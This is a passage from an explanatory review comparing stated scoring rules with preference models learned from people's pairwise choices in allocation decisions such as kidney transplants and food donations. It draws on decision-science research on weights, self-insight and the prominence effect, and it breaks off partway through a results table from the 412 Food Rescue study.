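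Twenty interviews show that people describe their decisions in all these ways, but not how common each way is. The researchers had only the participants' own accounts, which they acknowledge may leave out considerations that influenced a decision but didn't come up in conversation.

### The case for stated rules, and the missing numbers

Stated rules give people control over what the model may consider. Almost all the kidney participants volunteered that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count. A rule can exclude these factors, whereas a learned model excludes them only if the designer leaves them out. Rules can also cover exceptions too rare to appear among 50 random pairs, such as the charity without a freezer. Anyone can see which rule or how many points settled a case, so people can object to that rule and change it. In scoring sessions at 412 Food Rescue, stakeholders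 wrote such models themselves.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) describes how, in 1970, he suggested that his university divide fellowship cuts among departments using a point system based on explicit measures of merit and need. He was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, a committee adopted such a system after realising that it could not defend cuts based on intuition, either politically or ethically.

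The usual reply is that people can name the features that matter but can't say how much each one counts. Aubert, Esculier and Lienert (2020), in *Recommendations for online elicitation of swing weights from citizens in environmental decision-making*, asked 298 residents of the Paris region for swing weights in an online survey about future wastewater systems. Only 12% (about 36 people) followed the procedure correctly, and their weights differed significantly from everyone else's. Most respondents said they were uncertain about their answers. An analyst working with each person might have prevented many of the mistakes, but that would be expensive for a service with hundreds of stakeholders. Even people who follow the procedure may misjudge what drives their choices, as research on people's insight into their own weights has long suggested.

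A designer can also ask for less. Edwards and Barron's SMARTER method has people rank the swings and uses a formula to turn the ranks into weights. With n features, the weight of the feature in place i is

wᵢ = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/n)

This is the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. It gives three features weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, and two features weights of 0.75 and 0.25. *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found it the most accurate of three such formulas, all of which were surprisingly good at identifying the best alternative. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* compared eight methods with a large sample of weights that real decision makers had given, and found that a different method, sum reciprocal, came closest on average. It gives two features weights of 0.67 and 0.33.

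The kidney participants could probably have given such a ranking, but they would have needed to know the ranges first. In the food example, narrowing the poverty range to 0–30% cuts poverty's points from 60 to 43, so travel moves into first place even though the person's view hasn't changed.

### Do crude weights do well enough?

The missing numbers matter less if rough weights give nearly the same results as exact ones, and Dawes collected evidence from prediction tasks that they do. He calls a linear model "proper" if its weights are statistically fitted to best predict a known outcome, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else, including intuition, chance or a decision to make them all equal. The table shows the correlation between each kind of prediction and the true outcome, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

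| What the judges predicted | Judges | Linear model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
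| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan randomized only the size of the random weights. They put all the features on a common scale and made sure that each counted in the right direction. The linear model of the judges is the most similar to a learned model, because its weights come from people's own judgements. It beat the judges in every task, and Dawes and others had attributed this to the model filtering out the judges' inconsistency. But equal weights beat the model every time. Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing the features and knowing which way each one counts, but bad at combining them.

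Fitted weights also need 15 to 20 observations per feature, according to Dawes, before they predict new cases better than equal weights do. For the seven features in Lee and colleagues' food study, that would mean 105 to 140 answers per person, but they had only 34 to 43 for fitting. The true requirement for pairwise comparisons may be higher, because Dawes's rule comes from predicting numerical outcomes, and a choice between two charities carries less information than a number.

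It is less clear whether this carries over to moral trade-offs, because no later event can show that a kidney should have gone to the other patient. Dawes recommends crude weights even when nobody can measure the outcome, as when a department wants to admit students who will flourish over a whole career, but in that case an outcome exists and everyone wants to predict the same one. Stakeholders who disagree about who should get food or kidneys often agree on whether each feature counts for or against a recipient, but disagree about how much it counts. Equal weights would remove that disagreement, which a model of each person is supposed to record.

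The arithmetic behind Dawes's result does carry over, since it concerns how similar two weighted sums are, whatever they measure. If one person gives poverty a weight of 0.6 and travel 0.4, and another does the reverse, they will agree on about 87% of randomly drawn pairs, provided the two features are uncorrelated and follow bell curves with the same spread. A rough statement of someone's weights will therefore reproduce most of their verdicts. However, the disagreements all fall in the half of the pairs where poverty favors one charity and travel favors the other, and the two people disagree on 25% of those.

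They would disagree more often if the poorer areas also tended to be farther away. Dawes notes that the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 if X and Y are unrelated, and that such results generally hold as long as the features are not negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the sums falls to 0.50, and at −0.8 it falls to zero. Stillwell and Edwards, of the University of Southern California, showed that results also become sensitive to the weights when an analyst takes the sensible step of removing dominated options, which are those that some other option matches or beats on every feature. The remaining options are strong on one feature and weak on another.

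Dawes's example of a value conflict is a dispute over which bullets the Denver police should use. Policymakers named three concerns: stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. They could not agree on the weights, so the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested equal ones. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each concern. The winning bullet stopped attackers better than the one then in use and was less likely to cause injury or threaten bystanders. The city council and all the other parties accepted it. Since it was better on all three counts, they could prefer it to the old bullet without agreeing on weights.

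The choice among the best bullets did depend on the weights. Dawes notes in a footnote that only eight bullets were undominated, and any set of weights would have picked one of them. The experts' ratings for serious injury and for risk to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on the three concerns put about two-thirds of the total weight on avoiding harm and one-third on stopping the attacker.

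## What can each kind of model fail to express?

Rough weights can do well only if the person's view has the form of a weighted sum, and many ordinary views do not. In a weighted sum, each extra unit of a feature adds the same amount to an alternative's score, regardless of the feature's starting level or the values of the other features.

### Thresholds and interactions

A person might care whether a kidney patient has dependents but not how many, and otherwise prefer the patient with more years of life to gain. This person would choose a patient with one dependent and 10 years to gain over one with no dependents and 15 years, and a patient with one dependent and 15 years over one with two dependents and 10 years. A model that gives a fixed weight to each dependent and each year can't fit both choices, because the first requires one dependent to weigh more than five years and the second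 requires it to weigh less. A written rule can express the same view in one line.

A weighted sum of individual features also cannot express interactions between them. Suppose a stakeholder cares about years of life only when the patient has no dependents. In a weighted sum, ten more years raise the score by the same amount for every patient, so the model cannot count years only for patients without dependents.

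A designer can repair both faults by adding features. A feature that is 1 for any patient with dependents and 0 otherwise captures the threshold, and multiplying the years by a marker for having no dependents captures the interaction. But the designer has to know which extra features a given person needs. Trying them all would add 35 weights for seven features with five possible cut-offs each, and another 21 for the products of every two features. Lee and colleagues, who had 40 to 50 answers per person, found that extra terms made their predictions worse.

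### A consistent rule that produces a cycle

Some people consider features in a strict order and let the first decisive one determine their choice. Flanigan and Si point out that steeply decreasing weights can imitate this rule, as long as the differences between alternatives cannot be arbitrarily small. For example, if years come in whole numbers and nobody has more than nine dependents, weights of 10 per year and 1 per dependent make any difference in years outweigh any difference in dependents.

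This no longer works when the person wants to ignore small differences, as in the earlier list that ranked three charities in a circle. Suppose the rule is to choose the patient who would gain more years if the difference is at least five, and otherwise the one with more dependents. Patient X would gain 20 years and has no dependents, patient Y would gain 16 and has one, and patient Z would gain 12 and has two.

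| Comparison | Difference in years | Deciding feature | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 4 | Dependents | Y |
| Y and Z | 4 | Dependents | Z |
| X and Z | 8 | Years | X |

These answers would require Y to score higher than X, Z higher than Y, and X higher than Z. No method that gives each patient one score can satisfy all three conditions, even if it uses a neural network. If the three comparisons appear equally often in the data, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is highest when all three patients have the same score, so the fitted model gives every answer a probability of 50%. This makes someone who follows the rule perfectly look like someone who answers at random. Repeating the questions would reveal the difference, because the person following the rule would give the same answers every time.

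A stated model can record the rule, but the cycle is still a problem when one kidney must go to one of the three patients. The person then has to add an instruction, such as "drop everyone who is at least five years behind the leader, then choose the patient with the most dependents". Y then gets the kidney. But if X leaves the waiting list, Z gets it instead, so the choice between Y and Z depends on whether X is on the list, even though X wouldn't get the kidney either way. Some people would accept this, and others would take it as a reason to change the rule.

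### Models that process each feature before adding

Cousins and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, built a type of model that can learn thresholds and interactions from a person's choices. It works in two stages. In the first stage, an "editing rule" turns the value of each feature into points. The rule may ignore the feature, apply a cut-off, or give fewer points for each further unit. In the second stage, a fixed rule combines the points. With Bradley–Terry as the fixed rule, the probability of choosing patient 1 over patient 2 is

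P(1 over 2) = σ(Σ [hᵢ(x₁ᵢ) − hᵢ(x₂ᵢ)])

Here x₁ᵢ and x₂ᵢ are the two patients' values on feature i, hᵢ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is the logistic function. If every hᵢ is a straight line, this is the ordinary linear model. For the person who cares only whether a patient has dependents, hᵢ is zero for no dependents and the same positive number for one or more. To capture interactions, the program can also learn a different editing rule for each value of another feature, which the researchers call the context.

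Cousins and colleagues derive this form from five axioms about a person's choice probabilities. The first three underlie ordinary random utility models: presentation order does not matter, two comparisons in a chain determine the third, and every probability can occur. The fourth is that if two changes affect different features of a patient, their combined effect follows from their separate effects. Adding it makes the score a sum of separate curves, one per feature. The fifth, which can replace the fourth, imposes the same condition only on features outside the context, so the curves can change shape with the context. Cousins and colleagues think many people would want their decisions to satisfy the first three axioms, but do not expect the other two to hold for everyone.

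They tested the models on the same kidney choices from 55 people that were used to test the simpler methods, and on 1,000 choices from each of the five simulated decision makers. The patients in the first study differed in dependents, years of life gained, alcohol consumption and crimes. Those in the second differed in elderly dependents, years of life gained, waiting time, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out answers.

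| Model | First study (15 people) | Second study (40 people) | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic classifier | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Generalized additive model | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Drift-diffusion model | 89% | 88% | not tested |

The generalized additive model also learns a curve for each feature. The drift-diffusion model, which comes from psychology, uses response times as well as choices. The two-stage model may have done better than the additive one because the researchers restricted it more. They required each curve to only rise or only fall, and they used the same curves for both patients, which Cousins and colleagues explain in the 2025 preprint halves the number of things to learn.

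With real people, though, the two-stage model was at most one percentage point more accurate than the straight-line model, so the case for it depends on whether its curves describe how people decide. In the model fitted to one participant in the first study, having one dependent rather than none mattered far more than having two rather than one, crimes hardly counted, and years gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents. This model predicted 78% of the participant's held-out answers, compared with 76% for the logistic classifier and 70% for a decision tree. The first two figures had standard deviations of five and four points, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the two-stage model's more detailed account. The researchers say user studies are still needed to show whether people understand and trust such models.

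The simulated decision makers are a better test of the curves because their true rules are known. One of them counted points, and the model's curves for dependents and waiting time rose at the cut-offs that decision maker used. But the model learned from 1,000 answers, far more than the 40 to 50 in the food study.

Even this decision maker does not fit the axioms exactly, because its noisy count gives one point to the patient who would gain more years, however small the difference. If three patients would gain 20, 16 and 12 years and are otherwise identical, it picks the patient with more years with probability 0.84 in every pair. In a two-stage model, the gap in points between 20 and 12 years is the sum of the two smaller gaps. If each smaller gap gives a probability of 0.84, Bradley–Terry gives about 0.97 for 20 years against 12.

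For the same reason, the two-stage models the researchers fitted cannot represent the cycle of X, Y and Z. Making the editing rules depend on a context does not help, because an editing rule uses only one patient's features, while the five-year rule depends on the difference between two patients.

The researchers' broadest definition does allow the cycle, because it permits any second-stage rule. The model could leave both features unedited, check the gap in years and then count dependents. The researchers also prove that any pattern of choices among a countable set of alternatives can be written as a function of the difference between two scores, if the only requirement is that the order of presentation doesn't matter. For example, if X, Y and Z have scores of 1, 2 and 4, a rule that a lead of 1 or 2 wins and a lead of 3 loses reproduces the cycle. But these scores are only labels, and they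 don't help predict how the person would judge a fourth patient.

Cousins and colleagues ask whether a model that rules out violations of the axioms matches how people actually decide or an idealised version of how they decide. For a model that votes on someone's behalf, the idealised version may be better if the person gives up the five-year rule after seeing the cycle, but if they keep the rule, the model misrepresents them.

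### Wishes that leave no trace in single cases

A person may also have wishes that no single comparison can express, even with the right features and flexible curves. Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, each weighted by importance. Each priority is a ranking of whole decision rules. To find out what a priority implies for one case, one changes a complete rule's output in that case alone and checks whether the new rule ranks higher or lower.

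If a stakeholder's priority is to keep drives short, sending a donation to the nearer charity improves the rule by the same amount wherever the other donations go. Flanigan and Si call such a priority perfectly separable. They prove that the usual random utility models, with one score per alternative, describe exactly those people whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who are never undecided.

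A wish for an even split, by contrast, gives no reason to prefer either recipient when each donation is considered on its own. Suppose ten identical donations will go to two equally needy organisations, A and B, and someone wants each to get five. A rule is better the closer it brings A's total to five. For any one donation, the other nine can be divided between A and B in 2⁹ = 512 ways. In 256 of these, A gets four or fewer of the nine, so giving it the remaining donation moves its total one closer to five. In the other 256, A gets five or more, so giving it the remaining donation moves its total one further away. Over all 512 cases, the two effects cancel out.

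Flanigan and Si call a priority perfectly inseparable if, as here, the arguments for the two sides are equal in number and strength. A person asked about one case has to sum up all the possible backgrounds, perhaps by averaging them or by looking at the most extreme. Because the arguments mirror each other, any method that treats all backgrounds alike gives A and B the same support, and the priority drops out of the answer. A heavier weight on the even split shrinks the weights on the person's other priorities by the same factor, which only makes the answers noisier. Since random utility models allow for any amount of noise, a weight of zero and a weight of 0.99 on the even split would fit the answers equally well. No program can recover this weight from comparisons of this kind, even with unlimited data and even if the designer suspects that the wish exists.

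The resulting model can be very bad. Suppose the person gives an even split a weight of 0.95 and short drives a weight of 0.05, and A is slightly closer. Only the drive affects the individual answers, so the person leans towards A every time and the learned model sends all ten donations there. Score each priority from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best:

| Donations to A and B | Even split | Short drives | Weighted total |
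|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
| 10–0 (learned model) | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0–10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this person's own standards, the learned model is almost as bad as the worst possible rule. Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts the person's answers to further single comparisons as well as any model could.

Wishes that do affect the person's answers can instead lead the program to a wrong recommendation. If the person wants a 6–4 split in favour of A, giving A a particular donation helps in 382 of the 512 backgrounds and hurts in 130. Someone who averages over them will favour A in every comparison, and a model fitted to those answers will again recommend 10–0. Flanigan and Si construct a similar case with two donations. They also note that inseparable priorities can themselves produce cycles, or preferences whose strengths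 no set of scores can match, and that an analyst could mistake either for inconsistency.

A requirement of equal treatment can be lost in the same way. Someone may want two cases that differ only in the patients' religion to have the same outcome. When asked about one case, they can accept either outcome as long as the other case gets the same one. A learned model that does not use religion will treat the two cases alike, but this results from the designer's choice of features rather than the person's answers.

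The proof assumes that people give no special weight to the backgrounds they consider likely. A volunteer who believes that B usually loses out might choose B to compensate, and the program would record a preference for B. Another might treat the survey questions as a series of real donations and alternate between A and B, which would look like noise. The result also does not show how many stakeholders have such wishes, although Flanigan and Si cite a large body of research showing that people care about how benefits are distributed.

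### Counting past donations

The designer can capture part of a stakeholder's wish for an even split by adding each organisation's past donations as a feature. The stakeholder then answers questions such as "A has received four donations and B five; who should get this one?" Someone who wants an even split now has a reason to choose A. A linear model can learn a negative weight on donations received, and if A and B are otherwise equal, it will alternate between them and split ten donations 5–5.

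This works less well when other features favour one organisation. Suppose each past donation lowers an organisation's score by 0.2, and A's shorter drive raises its score by 0.5. A then wins until it is three donations ahead, after which B and A alternate, so ten donations split 6–4. Over 100 donations the split would be 51–49, since A's lead never exceeds three. The designer also has to choose when to restart the count. Restarting it every ten donations would give A six out of every ten indefinitely.

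A model that uses only counts of past donations also cannot account for future ones. Suppose the last five of the ten donations are frozen meat, and only B has a freezer. A 5–5 split then requires giving A all of the first five. The model instead alternates from the start, giving A three of the first five and B two. B must then receive the last five, so A ends up with three donations and B with seven.

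Other wishes require other records, such as totals by neighbourhood to give each one a fair share, or the outcomes of similar cases to ensure equal treatment. The designer has to think of these records in advance, because when a wish doesn't affect people's answers, those answers can't reveal the missing feature. Asking people to compare whole outcomes, such as a 5–5 split and a 7–3 split, would reveal the wish directly. Asking them what they want would too, since a stated model can include the instruction "give each organisation five of every ten donations".

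### Where stated models run out

Written rules apply only to the situations their author imagined. "Never drive more than 40 minutes" and "no frozen meat for a charity without a freezer" are both sensible, but if the only charity with a freezer is 45 minutes away, together they exclude every charity for a frozen delivery. A linear model would always name a recipient, though perhaps one that cannot store the food. With the rules, a dispatcher can at least see the gap and step in.

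The person can add an exception that allows longer drives for frozen food, but each new exception may conflict with existing ones. Ten exceptions form 45 pairs and 20 form 190, and the person must decide which exception takes priority in every pair that can apply to the same delivery. A weighted sum resolves all such conflicts with one weight per feature. This is crude, but the person doesn't have to work through combinations that may never occur.

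A wish can also be easy to state but unclear. If A serves 100 people and B serves 300, "a fair share for everyone" could mean five donations each, or one donation to A for every three to B. Flanigan and Si note that a priority stated in words often has several reasonable mathematical versions, and that the person may not know which one they mean.

Some considerations occur to people only when they face a concrete case. Flanigan and Si quote a participant in the kidney interviews who was considering a patient with a dependent and only ten years to gain. If the dependent was a child, the participant reasoned, those years would be "the difference between leaving a child and leaving a young adult". The value of the ten years then depends on the child's age, which the description did not include. Someone writing general rules about years and dependents could easily miss this consideration. A model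 fitted only to the participant's choice would also miss it, because it could record only a vote for or against dependents. The consideration emerged because the participant was thinking aloud about a particular pair.

Flanigan and Si connect such gaps to psychological research suggesting that people do not think of everything they value each time they make a judgement, especially when they have little reason to think hard. They propose asking people to describe their priorities first, then asking for reasons after each comparison, adding any new priority to the list and reinterpreting earlier answers in light of it. They have not tested this procedure, which depends on the most important priorities coming to mind most readily. That may not happen for a consideration that rarely applies but is decisive when it does, such as the freezer, if none of the comparisons involves frozen food.

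## Do stated weights match the weights inferred from choices?

When a person's view has the form of a weighted sum, both methods should recover the same weights. Psychologists were testing this long before anyone built models to vote for stakeholders. In a typical study, a judge such as a doctor rates several dozen cases that all list the same cues (the field's word for features). A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the ratings. The judge then says how much each cue counted, often by dividing 100 points among them, and the researchers compare the two sets of weights.

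Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that judges had limited insight into their own weights. The three strongest cues usually accounted for more than 80% of the variation in ratings that the regression explained, however many cues a case contained, and the strongest alone usually accounted for more than 40%. The judges believed they had used the information more evenly, and they gave too many points to minor cues and too few to major ones.

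Some of this pattern can come from how researchers measure importance. Suppose a judge's true weights on three unrelated cues with the same spread are 3, 2 and 1. Each cue's contribution to the variance in the ratings is proportional to the square of its weight, so the contributions are in the ratio 9:4:1.

| | Cue 1 | Cue 2 | Cue 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weight | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Points from a judge with perfect insight | 50 | 33 | 17 |
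| Share of the explained variation | 64% | 29% | 7% |

A researcher who compares the points with the shares of variation will wrongly conclude that this judge overrates the minor cue. Comparing the points with the regression weights avoids this error.

Other studies decide whether a judge used a cue by testing whether its regression weight is statistically significant. Beckstead objects that this ignores type II error, the failure to detect an effect that exists. Suppose a judge rates 40 cases with eight cues, and one cue explains 9% of the variation that the other seven leave unexplained. A test at the usual 5% level will miss that cue about half the time. If six of the eight cues have this much influence, the tests will detect only three of them on average, and a judge who truthfully reports using all six will seem to be exaggerating.

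### Recognising one's own policy

In 1989, Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty responded to the pessimistic findings with a different test. They showed people several policies, each a set of weights fitted to one person's judgments, and asked them to pick out their own. A surprising number could, which suggests that people know more about their policies than their point allocations show.

Recognizing a policy requires less knowledge than stating its weights, though. Someone who knows only that they put poverty first can find their own policy if everyone else in the array put travel time first. A correct pick therefore shows that the person knows roughly what their policy is, but not that they could have stated the weights.

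In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions*, 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those the researchers had fitted to their decisions. If the stated policy were the doctor's real view and the fitted one a statistical accident, the doctors would probably have recognised the stated policy more easily. However, a sample of 32 could miss a modest difference, and a doctor may fail to recognise a stated policy because it was a rough guess.

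Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes these studies as comparing two attempts to recover a judge's model, one by statistics and the other by asking the judge to describe it. A fault in either attempt can produce a mismatch. The regression may fit a straight line to the choices of a judge who uses a cut-off, or the question about importance may leave out the range of each feature. Most of the kidney interviewees in Keswani and colleagues' study could say which features weighed more but not by how much. Treating their answers as precise weights could have produced a mismatch with their choices, but this would have been weak evidence about their self-knowledge.

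### Choosing and matching

Tests of insight assume that a person has one set of weights, which both methods are trying to find. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, a reprint of an article from 1988, gave evidence against this assumption. One of their problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Respondents considered two programmes:

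| | Deaths per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

When people chose between the two programmes, 67% favoured X. Other respondents saw the same table without the cost of X and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally attractive, a procedure called matching. Anyone who prefers X at $55 million should name a higher figure, because X would have to cost more to be only as good as Y. Only 4% of the answers implied a preference for X.

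X prevents 70 more deaths than Y and costs $43 million more, or about $614,000 per death prevented. With a linear score, choosing X means valuing each prevented death at no less than that. Someone who writes $40 million in the blank is valuing it at ($40 million − $12 million) / 70, or $400,000. Choosing X and writing $40 million conflict even if the score is not linear, as long as a cheaper programme is better than a more expensive one with the same effect.

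Tversky and colleagues attribute the gap to what each task encourages people to do. Most people consider lives more important than money, which makes lives the more prominent feature. In a choice, people can simply take the option that is better on that feature, which is also easy to justify. Matching requires them to work out how much money offsets a given number of deaths, so they have to consider both features. The prominent feature therefore gets more weight in choice than in matching, a pattern known as the prominence effect.

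Later experiments make it harder than the road safety result alone did to treat one method as right and the other as biased. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important feature more often when choosing or judging how strongly they preferred it than when matching or putting a monetary value on each option. Ratings fell in between. Each procedure therefore gives the main feature a somewhat different weight. Matching may also have its own bias, since answering in dollars could draw extra attention to cost. Without an independent reason to trust one of the tasks, none of them can be assumed to measure a weight that existed before the question was asked.

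The same thing could happen with the food donation. Recipient A is 15 minutes away with 12% poverty, and recipient B is 45 minutes away with 48% poverty. A volunteer might say the two would be equally good if B were 35 minutes away. On the rescaled features, a poverty difference of 0.60 then offsets a travel difference of 0.33, so the poverty weight is 0.56 times the travel weight. Because B is farther away than 35 minutes, a model built from this answer sends the donation to A. If poverty is the prominent feature for this volunteer, she may still pick B when asked to choose, which implies a ratio above 0.83. A model learned from her choices would have the higher ratio, and testing it on more of her choices would not reveal the mismatch with her stated weights, because those choices would favor poverty in the same way.

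### Which weights predict what people want to buy?

Marketing researchers have compared the two methods mostly by how well each predicts a person's preferences among products. Conjoint analysis infers the weights from people's reactions to whole or partial product descriptions, while the "self-explicated" method asks people to rate the features directly. Sattler and Hensel-Börner (2007), in *A Comparison of Conjoint Measurement with Self-Explicated Approaches*, attribute the popularity of conjoint analysis partly to a presumption that it is more valid than simpler and cheaper techniques.

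The evidence for that presumption is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *Surprising Robustness of the Self-Explicated Approach to Customer Preference Structure Measurement* (1997), Srinivasan and Park asked people for their weights, then ran a conjoint analysis on the features each person considered most important. The stated weights alone predicted slightly better than the stated and conjoint weights combined, but the difference was not statistically significant.

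Netzer and Srinivasan (2011), in *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, ran two larger comparisons, mostly with students. Their own method asks people to rank the features by the value of moving each one from its worst level to its best. People then split 100 points between two such improvements at a time, and a program chooses which two to show next. They compared this with:

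- traditional importance ratings on a seven-point scale
- adaptive conjoint analysis and the fast polyhedral method, both of which start from importance ratings and add graded comparisons of partly described products
- a fixed set of 21 point splits, with no ranking and no adaptive choice of questions

The camera study had 151 usable participants and 12 features, and the laptop study had 189 usable participants and 14 features. Participants ranked sets of four fully described products, two sets in the camera study and four in the laptop study, and these rankings were used to test the predictions. The table shows how often each method predicted a participant's favourite of the four (25% by guessing) and which product in each pair the participant ranked higher (50% by guessing).

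| Method | Cameras: favourite | Cameras: pairs | Laptops: favourite | Laptops: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings | 45% | 67% | not tested | not tested |
| Adaptive conjoint analysis | 40% | 64% | 46% | 68% |
| Fast polyhedral method | 44% | 66% | not tested | not tested |
| Fixed point splits | not tested | not tested | 46% | 69% |
| Ranking and adaptive point splits | 61% | 72% | 54% | 71% |

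In the camera study, adding 21 product comparisons to the importance ratings did not improve the predictions. The method of asking for the weights mattered more. Ranking the features and using a single point split to set the distance between the most and least important ones already predicted 52% of the favourites.

When people rate importance, they can say that everything is important. The weights from the ratings varied about half as much across features as the weights from the adaptive point splits. This flatness resembles the flat point allocations in the studies of judges, and it suggests that some of the apparent poor insight came from how the question was asked. Netzer and Srinivasan also tried stretching and compressing the differences between the weights, but the ratings predicted best unchanged. So the ratings were probably wrong about which features mattered more, as well as about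 how much.

If choices exaggerate the most important feature, as the prominence effect predicts, stretching the differences between stated weights should make them better at predicting choices. In the same exercise, slightly compressing the differences worked better for the adaptive method. No further adjustment helped when the researchers used a statistical procedure that pulls each person's noisy weights towards the group average. This suggests that the road safety gap may not carry over to products with a dozen features, where the best option on one feature can easily be worse on several others.

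These studies cannot show whether stated weights are better than learned models, because none of the methods in the table relies on choices alone. Netzer and Srinivasan leave a comparison with choice-based conjoint analysis to later research, noting doubts about whether that method can find stable weights for one person when there are many features. They also invented the method that performed best. When they applied the same group-averaging procedure to both it and adaptive conjoint analysis, its lead in predicting favourite laptops fell from eight percentage points to four and was no longer significant.

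Food and kidney models, with four to seven features, are also easier to learn from choices. However, the kidney models' accuracy of about 90% is not comparable with the 72% for cameras, because the kidney test pairs often involved no trade-off.

A model can also predict choices well with the wrong weights, since someone who puts poverty first and someone who puts travel time first can choose the same option in most pairs. That error matters less in a purchase forecast than in a model meant to represent what the person values.

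### Ignorance, noise or two different questions

Suppose a stakeholder says that poverty counts twice as much as travel time, but her choices imply that it counts only 0.9 times as much. She may not know her own weights, or her choices may be too few or too inconsistent to reveal them. Or stating weights and making choices may lead her to form different judgements, neither of which is a mistaken report of the other.

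With 40 answers, a mismatch between stated and inferred weights could well be noise. Suppose a respondent follows a Bradley–Terry model with a poverty weight of 3 and a travel weight of −2, so the true ratio of their sizes is 1.5. Suppose also that the pairs are random, with both features varying evenly and independently over their ranges. By a rough calculation of the sampling error, the fitted ratio would fall below about 0.9 or above about 2.6 in one survey out of three. With seven features, each ratio would be even less certain.

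Stated weights are noisy too. In the camera study, people's point splits were highly consistent with one another, but 11% of them contradicted the ranking the same person had just given. The correlation between that ranking and the final order of the weights was 0.82, even though the program used the ranking to fill in features it had not asked about.

Noise explains the road safety result less well. If each person has a settled preference and errors never make the less preferred programme the likelier choice, people who prefer Y will choose X at most half the time. For 67% to choose X, then, at least 34% must really prefer it. If matching answers are also equally likely to be too high or too low, at least half of that 34%, or 17% of all respondents, should name a cost above $55 million, but only 4% did.

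The best explanation for this gap is that the two tasks elicited different judgements. Poor self-knowledge is not a natural explanation here either, because matching, like choice, asks people to judge two particular programmes rather than describe their weights. The decision was about public policy with lives at stake, which makes it much closer to allocating kidneys than to buying a camera. However, the problem had only two features, and because different people answered the two versions, the results do not show how far any one person's weights would move.

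An experiment that put both methods to the same people twice could separate the three explanations. The repeated answers would show how reliable each method is, and a standard correction would then remove the effect of the noise:

corrected correlation = r(stated, fitted) / √(r(stated, stated again) × r(fitted, fitted again))

Suppose stated and fitted weights correlate at 0.60. When each set is measured twice, the two measurements correlate at 0.80 for stated weights and 0.75 for fitted weights. The correlation between stated and fitted weights, corrected for this noise, is 0.60 / √(0.80 × 0.75), or about 0.77. Noise would then account for some of the mismatch but not all of it, since a corrected correlation would be close to 1 if noise were enough to explain it.

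The same people could also do matching on some of the pairs they had chosen from. If the matched trade-offs agreed with the fitted weights but not with the stated ones, poor self-knowledge would be the likelier cause, because two tasks that need no self-description would have given the same result. If the matched trade-offs agreed with the stated weights and only the choices leaned towards the prominent feature, the problem would lie in what choosing elicits. If all three differed after correcting for noise, it would be hard to argue that the person has a single set of weights.

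Two studies of moral choices have each used part of this design. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* repeated kidney comparisons over several sessions, which shows how consistent the choices are. Keswani and colleagues asked people to describe their weights, but gave each person only three comparisons. Neither study provides the data needed to estimate the corrected correlation. Noise in 40 answers can produce a gap as large as the one between the stakeholder's two ratios, 2 and 0.9, so a designer could start by repeating some of her comparisons and asking for her weights again.

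## Which model do participants accept as their own?

If a stakeholder's stated and inferred weights still differ after such checks, the designer can show her both models and ask which one represents her view. Lee and colleagues did this with 15 people connected to the nonprofit 412 Food Rescue: employees of donor organisations, staff of recipient charities, volunteer drivers and the nonprofit's staff.

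### Two models of each person

The study began with 23 participants. In the first session, each answered 40 to 50 comparisons, which the researchers used to train that participant's first learned model. In the second session, participants wrote a scoring sheet using printed descriptions of the features. The researchers set no limits on the points, but used 0 to 30 in their examples. Participants then tried the sheet on three to five pairs and adjusted it. This took about an hour, and two people booked another half hour to revise further. Thirteen participants later answered another 50 to 100 comparisons on their own, which the researchers used to retrain those participants' learned models.

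Before the third session, all participants answered the same 50 new pairs, which the researchers kept for testing. The researchers drew each model as graphs showing how many points it gave across the range of each feature. They put both models on the same scale, called them "Model X" and "Model Y", and introduced both as the participant's own creations. Over 60 to 90 minutes, a researcher explained the graphs, showed how well the predictions matched, and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, working out the scores on paper. Participants then chose the model that best represented their thinking, and only afterwards learned which was which.

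Ten participants chose the learned model and five chose the stated one. The table shows how many of the 50 new answers each model predicted. It covers 14 people, because F1, a staff member who chose the learned model, did not answer the new pairs.

| Participant | Learned model | Stated model | Learned minus stated (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2 (donor) | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| D4 (donor) | 78% | 68% | +10 |
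| F2 (412 Food Rescue staff) | 92% | 68% | +24 |
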